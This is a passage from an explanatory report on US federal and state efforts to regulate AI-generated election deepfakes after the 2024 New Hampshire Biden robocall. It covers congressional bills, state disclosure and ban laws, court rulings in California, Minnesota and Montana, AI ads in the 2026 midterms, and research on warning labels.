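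Fischer objected to both bills. She said the ban recycled parts of the For the People Act, a failed Democratic elections bill, and that the ban's vague terms would "inevitably chill" protected speech. She also said it would prohibit political ads made with common image and video editing programs. That was an exaggeration, because the bill applied only to fakes that seemed authentic and would mislead a reasonable person. She compared the disclosure bill to two other failed Democratic proposals, the Honest Ads Act and the DISCLOSE Act.

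Klobuchar replied that Josh Hawley, the conservative Missouri Republican who co-sponsored the ban, would never have backed a radical bill, and that lawyers from both parties had drafted it narrowly. She again cited the fake New Hampshire call, which "people believed was him [Biden] calling on people not to vote". Hawley's support showed that the ban wasn't partisan, but it didn't resolve Fischer's complaint about the wording.

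Klobuchar had a stronger case for the disclosure bill. She noted that the Supreme Court had repeatedly upheld disclosure laws and that DeSantis himself had signed an AI disclosure law in Florida. McConnell's point still matters, because a notice about how an ad was made differs from one about who paid for it.

She also cited the Kamala Harris parody that Elon Musk had reposted the previous weekend as an example of why voters needed the notices. She conceded, according to the Congressional Record, that the ban would not cover the video because it was parody. The disclosure bill might not have covered it either, because the amended version applied only to paid communications and Musk could repost a video for free.

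Klobuchar hoped to return to the bills in the autumn. Schumer could have scheduled ordinary votes, but ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, and the House had a Republican majority. The bills lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. The guidance bill lapsed too, although nobody on the committee had opposed it, so limited floor time in an election year is a likelier reason for its failure than disagreement over speech.

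House members had introduced versions of all three bills in 2024. Derek Kilmer, a Washington Democrat, and Tony Gonzales, a Texas Republican, led the ban, and Joseph Morelle, a New York Democrat, led the disclosure bill. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, introduced the guidance bill, according to Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections*. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced a broader disclosure bill, which Inside Political Law (2024) presented as part of the response to deepfakes like the robocall. None of these bills became law.

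Some critics saw the robocall as a reason not to legislate. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that existing laws had "largely worked" to prevent significant harm. Officials did expose the call before the polls opened. But the jury acquitted Kramer and he has refused to pay his fine, so those laws have punished him less than Cato implies.

### A bill about voter suppression

Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, took a different approach in July 2024. His *Fraudulent Artificial Intelligence Regulations (FAIR) Elections Act of 2024* (2024) would have banned distributing AI-made content with false information about when, where or how to vote, or who was eligible, if the person distributing it knew it was false and meant to stop someone from voting. It also covered some deepfakes of election officials. The attorney general could have sought a court order, but the bill provided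 no fines or damages.

Merkley's bill came closest to describing what was wrong with Kramer's call, but it might not have covered the call. Faking the president's voice would not by itself have broken the bill's rule. The script only implied that people could not vote in both elections, so Kramer could have argued that it gave bad advice rather than false information about eligibility.

Merkley and four other Democrats introduced a new version in June 2026. The *Summary of The Fraudulent Artificial Intelligence Regulations (FAIR) Elections Act of 2026* (2026), from Merkley's office, cites the impersonation of Biden. The new bill would also stop the federal government from checking state voter rolls against its own databases. The Trump administration has encouraged states to allow these checks, so Trump would be very unlikely to sign the bill.

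### Where the bills stand now

Klobuchar reintroduced the ban as S. 1213 in March 2025, again with Hawley, Collins and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat. She reintroduced the guidance bill as S. 2346 that July. Both bills were still in the Rules Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 1213 (119th) Bill Overview* and its page on S. 2346. Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, introduced a House version of the ban in September 2025. Morelle introduced the *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026* on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors, all Democrats.

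Later that month, Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna, both California Democrats, reintroduced the AI Ads Act. The bill would explicitly include AI in FECA's ban on fraudulent misrepresentation, which the FEC already reads as covering AI. According to IANS's *US lawmakers move to ban deceptive AI ads* (2026), the bill would also extend the ban to anyone who falsely claims to act for a candidate, and drop the requirement that the false claim concern something "damaging" to another candidate or party. These changes would probably close the gap that left Kramer outside the existing ban.

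Congress has made more progress on deepfakes unrelated to elections. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill letting victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue (Steptoe, 2026). In June the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a bill on unauthorised deepfakes of people in general (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). Since senators have been willing to regulate these deepfakes, the main obstacle to an election law appears to be disagreement over political speech.

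Campaigns' use of deepfakes has made that disagreement more pressing. Axios' *Democrats eye 2027 crackdown on AI in election ads* (2026) reported that the Senate Republicans' campaign committee had made deepfakes of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, reciting comments he had written but not spoken on camera. Klobuchar's ban could cover such a video if viewers took it for real footage. Her supporters might welcome that, while Fischer could cite it as proof that the ban went too far.

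Democrats won both houses by wide margins in the November 2026 midterms and take control in January 2027, as the law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Morelle had told Axios in May that regulating AI in campaigns would "absolutely" be a priority for him. His party will be able to move bills out of committee and to the floor, which Klobuchar could not get the Republican Senate to do. But sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills, because all pending bills lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January.

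They will also need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto, and most bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate. A disclosure bill limited to paid ads would avoid Fischer's objection about unpaid speech, so it probably has a better chance than a ban. The guidance bill has the best record of Republican support, but it would not limit deepfakes.

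## What did the states enact, and have their laws held up?

By June 2026, 31 states had laws on election deepfakes, and most of these laws required a notice instead of banning the fakes. The laws have a mixed record in court. One federal judge struck down California's law on deceptive election content, another stopped Montana from enforcing its law against a group that had sued, and no court has yet decided whether Minnesota's ban is constitutional. In the 2026 midterms, most of the AI-made ads that researchers found didn't mention AI.

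### New Hampshire's law

The bill that became New Hampshire's law predates the robocall. The legislature's record, New Hampshire General Court's *HB1596 (2024) Detail* (2024), shows a draft from October 2023 and an introduction on 3 January 2024, 18 days before the calls. The lead sponsor was Angela Brennan, a Democrat from Bow.

The robocall may have helped the bill, since the House held its public hearing on 6 February, while the news was fresh. Even so, the House election committee split 10–10 in March and made no recommendation. The full House passed the bill by voice vote, then voted 182–168 in May to negotiate over the Senate's changes. Both chambers accepted a compromise in June, and Governor Chris Sununu signed it on 2 August.

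NHPR's *New Hampshire law requires more transparency in AI-generated political ads* (2024) connected the new law to the robocall. Brennan gave a broader reason for the law, that deepfake tools had become more accessible. She said it did not limit anyone's speech and only required that voters be told "that this is not real".

The final text, in New Hampshire General Court's *Bill Text* (2024), prohibits anyone from distributing, in the 90 days before an election, an AI-made message that they know, or should know, is a deepfake of "a candidate, election official, or party on the state or local ballot". It defines a deepfake as media in which a person's face, body or voice "has been digitally altered" so that the person appears to be someone else, or to say or do something they never did. Legislators dropped the original bill's test of whether a reasonable person would be fooled.

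A deepfake is legal if it carries a notice that AI manipulated or generated it and that it "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur". A recording must include the notice, clearly spoken, at the beginning and the end, and at least every two minutes if it runs longer than that.

The law exempts satire and parody, online platforms carrying other people's posts, and news reports that question a deepfake's authenticity. Broadcasters and publishers may run a paid ad as long as they don't remove or change the sponsor's disclaimer. The law also exempts recordings that depend mainly on a human impersonator working without AI, so it would not have applied if Kramer had hired an impressionist to read the same script.

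Under the law, only a candidate or election official depicted in the deepfake may sue, for damages or an order to stop distribution. The state can also investigate and prosecute, but its Justice Department had warned legislators that this would be difficult. In comments included in the New Hampshire General Court's *Bill Text* (2023), the department said that its Election Law Unit had two lawyers, two investigators and a paralegal when fully staffed, and lacked the software and training to tell real recordings from fakes. Legislators had those comments in December 2023, a month before the same office had to investigate the robocall.

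### Would it have covered the robocall?

Kramer's call meets most of the law's conditions. He distributed an AI-made recording two days before an election, knew it was fake and included no notice. He might have argued that Biden's voice was not "digitally altered" because the software generated a new recording, but that defence seems weak, since the law expressly covers messages created with generative AI.

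Biden's status as a write-in candidate is a bigger problem. His name was not on the primary ballot, and the law protects a candidate "on the state or local ballot". Kramer could have argued that this excludes write-in candidates. A prosecutor could have answered that the phrase modifies only "party", or that a ballot with a space for write-ins includes write-in candidates. No court appears to have settled the point. The ambiguity is odd, because the legislature passed the law five months after a deepfake of a write-in candidate.

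Even if the law covered Biden, the people who got the call could not have sued under it. Kathy Sullivan, whose phone number Kramer displayed on caller ID, could not have sued either, because the recording did not imitate her.

New Hampshire also created a separate crime that is not limited to elections. The law, whose text is in AGORA's *New Hampshire HB 1432 (Deepfakes)* (2024), makes it a felony to knowingly create or distribute a deepfake of an identifiable person in order to embarrass, harass, entrap, defame or extort that person, or cause them other financial or reputational harm. The victim can also sue. The law took effect on 1 January 2025 and has no 90-day window or ballot requirement, but it applies only to someone with one of these motives. Kramer was trying to keep Biden's supporters at home, or by his own account to warn the country, and neither is clearly an attempt to harm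 Biden's reputation.

### How the laws spread

Texas and California passed the first election deepfake laws in 2019. Minnesota, Washington and Michigan passed theirs in 2023, before the robocall. In July 2024, the FCC counted 11 states with such laws. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 in June 2026, according to Stefani Langehennig, an AI policy scholar at the University of Denver, in *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (Kansas Press Association, 2026). Of those, 28 had disclosure laws, which allow deepfakes that carry a notice. The other three, Maryland, Minnesota and Texas, prohibited certain deepfakes even with a notice.

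Most of the 31 states acted in 2024 or later, but the timing doesn't show that the robocall caused the laws. Voice and image generators were improving quickly, a presidential election was coming, and legislators had bills to copy. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom publicly attacked a different fake before signing new laws, a parody of Kamala Harris that Elon Musk had reposted.

The robocall's influence seems more likely in a law that Louisiana passed in May 2026, because the conduct it covers closely resembles what Kramer did. As Langehennig describes it, certain campaign calls that use AI to reproduce a public figure's voice must disclose this at the start. The state ethics board can fine violators up to $2,500 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones.

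In June, Louisiana added a disclosure law for campaign ads, with up to two years in prison for violators who damage a candidate's reputation or deceive voters. It doesn't require disclosure for deepfakes of candidates for federal office.

Maryland's prohibition took effect on 1 June 2026. It applies to people who knowingly or recklessly use a realistic deepfake to spread materially false information, with an intent such as influencing how someone votes. They must also harm, or intend to harm, a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition. The law doesn't define harm. A call meant to talk people out of voting would probably qualify, while a fake confession by a candidate might not. Violators face up to five years in prison. Maryland's election administrator must also publicly correct misinformation about voting procedures when it is credibly reported. New Hampshire officials did roughly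 the same after the robocall, though no law required it.

### California's laws in court

Newsom signed two of California's election deepfake laws on 17 September 2024. Christopher Kohls, who had made the Harris parody, sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

One of the laws, AB 2839, banned "materially deceptive" audio and video that showed a candidate saying or doing something that never happened, if it was likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances. It also covered some fakes of election officials and voting equipment, and it allowed parody only with a disclaimer. Unlike New Hampshire's law, it let anyone who received the material sue, so voters would have had a claim over a call like Kramer's.

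Judge John Mendez blocked AB 2839 two weeks after Newsom signed it, and struck it down permanently on 29 August 2025. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court, E.D. California, 2025), he found that the law singled out speech by its topic and treated some speakers more leniently than others. It also favoured one viewpoint, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. The law therefore faced strict scrutiny, the hardest First Amendment test, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means.

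According to the court's October 2024 order, California argued that AB 2839 restricted only knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm. The First Amendment has long left some lies of that kind unprotected, such as fraud and defamation. Mendez replied that fraud requires someone to have relied on the lie or been actually injured, while AB 2839 required neither. The law also went further than defamation, because it covered content that was merely "reasonably likely" to do harm, including to a candidate's "electoral prospects".

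Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but thought the state could have relied on fact-checking and on people rebutting false speech. He also found the law too vague, objected that it let uninjured people sue, and said a compulsory disclaimer would "kill the joke" in a parody. Counter-speech works well against a viral video that millions of people can see and criticise. It works less well against a private phone call two days before a vote, though officials and reporters in New Hampshire did manage to rebut the robocall.

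The other law, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to remove candidate deepfakes that users reported near an election. Musk's company X Corp. challenged it along with Kohls and others, and Mendez ruled for them on 5 August 2025, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). He relied on Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so he did not need the First Amendment to decide the case. California appealed that September. The two sides filed briefs in January and March 2026, and there is no sign yet of an appeals court ruling.

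### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota's law is harsher than California's but is still in force. It criminalizes sharing a deepfake within 90 days of an election without the depicted person's consent, if the intent is to injure a candidate or influence the result. The fake must be realistic enough to convince a reasonable person. Since 2024, a state or local candidate who breaks the law also forfeits the nomination or office. The law's wording would have fit Kramer's calls well if he had made them in Minnesota, because it covers sound recordings and does not require the depicted person to be on the ballot.

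Kohls also challenged Minnesota's law, with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared Musk's post of the Harris video. They asked for an order blocking the law during the case. A federal appeals court turned them down on 9 February 2026 without deciding whether the law violates the First Amendment. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reprints much of the opinion.

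The judges held that Kohls had no standing to sue because the law did not threaten him enough. He labels his videos as parody, so in their view no reasonable person would take them for real. Franson did have standing, because she had shared the video without a label. But she had voted for the law and then waited 16 months to sue over it, which the court decided was too long for her to get urgent relief. The trial judge can still consider her constitutional claim.

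In March, Kohls's lawyers asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. They point out that the word "parody" was in the video's title but not in the video, and that the law makes no exception for accompanying labels (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, 2026). They have a point about the text. Under the panel's reading, a clear enough parody label can take a video outside the ban, which brings Minnesota's law a little closer to a disclosure law. That reading makes the law easier to defend, but a speaker could not have learned from the statute that a label would have this effect.

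X Corp. has not received a First Amendment ruling in Minnesota either. In July 2025, the court paused the company's constitutional claims to wait for the Kohls appeal (internetcases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). That December, Judge Laura Provinzino rejected the company's Section 230 claim (MediaPost, *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*). X amended its complaint, and the state has asked her to dismiss it, arguing that the company has not shown a credible threat of prosecution (Law360, *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*).

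### Notices can fail too

Courts have often upheld disclosure rules for political ads, but Montana's experience suggests that even a law requiring only a notice may be vulnerable. A judge found the state's 2025 law likely unconstitutional. It requires a disclaimer on AI-made ads in the 60 days before an election, but only if they depict a candidate or party "with the intent to injure" their reputation or otherwise deceive voters, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026).

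A political committee called Accountability in State Government sent flyers with AI-altered photos of candidates, adding pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained, and Montana's Commissioner of Political Practices opened investigations. The committee and its treasurer, former Republican legislator Dan Bartel, sued in May 2026. Shortly before the August hearing, the commissioner said he would dismiss the complaints. The committee's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, who also represent Kohls, announced this in *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026).

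Judge Susan Watters went ahead anyway. Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* that Watters thought the earlier complaints gave the committee good reason to fear enforcement against its planned general election ads. On 16 September she issued a preliminary injunction. Like Mendez, she found that the state had a compelling interest but that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored (AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*). Under her order, Montana can still enforce the law against everyone except Bartel and the committee, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that judges should not usually block a policy for people who haven't sued.

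The California and Montana laws were both vulnerable because they targeted fakes that damage a candidate. New Hampshire's law also covers flattering deepfakes and exempts parody without requiring a label, so it should be easier to defend. But it still regulates the content of political speech, so a court could apply strict scrutiny. Bans are harder to defend because the state must also explain why a notice would not have been enough. Minnesota hasn't yet had to explain this to an appeals court.

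States are on firmer legal ground when they ban lies about how, when or where to vote. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states could prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. The Court made this remark in passing, in a case about political clothing at polling places, but it makes sense because anyone can check a false election date against the real one, banning it restricts no political opinion, and a voter who believes it may lose the chance to vote. A fake of a candidate saying something embarrassing is harder to separate from ordinary political attacks.

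Such a law would also apply whether or not the caller used AI. It might still not have covered Kramer's robocall, because the script contained no explicit false claim about voting rules.

### Could Washington override the state laws?

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. In it, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the FCC to consider overriding conflicting state laws with a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The order didn't single out election deepfake laws, and an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Private plaintiffs, not the Justice Department, brought the California, Minnesota and Montana cases.

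The FCC's plan is also unlikely to threaten these laws. A standard for AI models would apply mainly to the companies that build them, while most election deepfake laws apply to the people who distribute the fakes. The FCC might struggle to justify overriding state laws in any case. Carr objected to the 2024 ad proposal on the grounds that Congress had not authorised it, and opponents could make the same argument against the FCC's plan.

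The Federal Election Campaign Act (FECA) is a more practical limit. It can override state rules, so it is unclear how far states can regulate deepfakes of candidates for Congress or president.

### The 2026 midterms

By early September 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found at least 164 ads that campaigns and groups had made or enhanced with AI, backed by nearly $80 million in spending. Langehennig reported that about seven in ten carried no AI disclosure. That share doesn't measure violations, because the count includes harmless uses of AI, and some of the ads ran in states without a disclosure law or in federal races that state law didn't cover.

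An ad in New York's race for governor is a clearer test, because it concerned a state office in a state that requires disclosure. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate, ran a 43-second video in which AI-made versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani stroll through a park, having a conversation that makes them look bad. The ad states in small text that Blakeman's campaign paid for it but does not mention AI, according to *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026). The state Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections in August.

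No penalty is known in that case, and the Montana complaints ended when the regulator promised to drop them. Two disputes are too few to show how 31 states enforce their laws, but they do show that a complaint can take weeks or months to resolve, by which time an ad may already have influenced voters. Blakeman's campaign is also easy to find because its name is on the ad, whereas New Hampshire took a month to identify Kramer.

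### Do the notices work?

A campaign that obeys a disclosure law may still mislead people who ignore the notice. A 2025 study in *PNAS Nexus* tested warning labels in two experiments, in which 7,579 Americans saw social media posts with misleading AI-generated images, with or without labels. In Langehennig's summary, people who saw labels were less likely to believe the posts' claims. But labels that only identified the image as AI-generated had little effect on people's willingness to share or otherwise engage with the post.

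The experiments provide some support for New Hampshire's wording, which includes both that AI was involved and that the speech or conduct "did not occur." The FCC's proposed notice would have mentioned only the AI. But the experiments used images in posts, so they are weaker evidence about a voice on the phone, and they did not measure votes.

Labels can also make people doubt true information. In another study, people rated headlines as less accurate when they were labeled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true. A law that requires notices on harmless uses of AI could therefore hurt honest campaigns.
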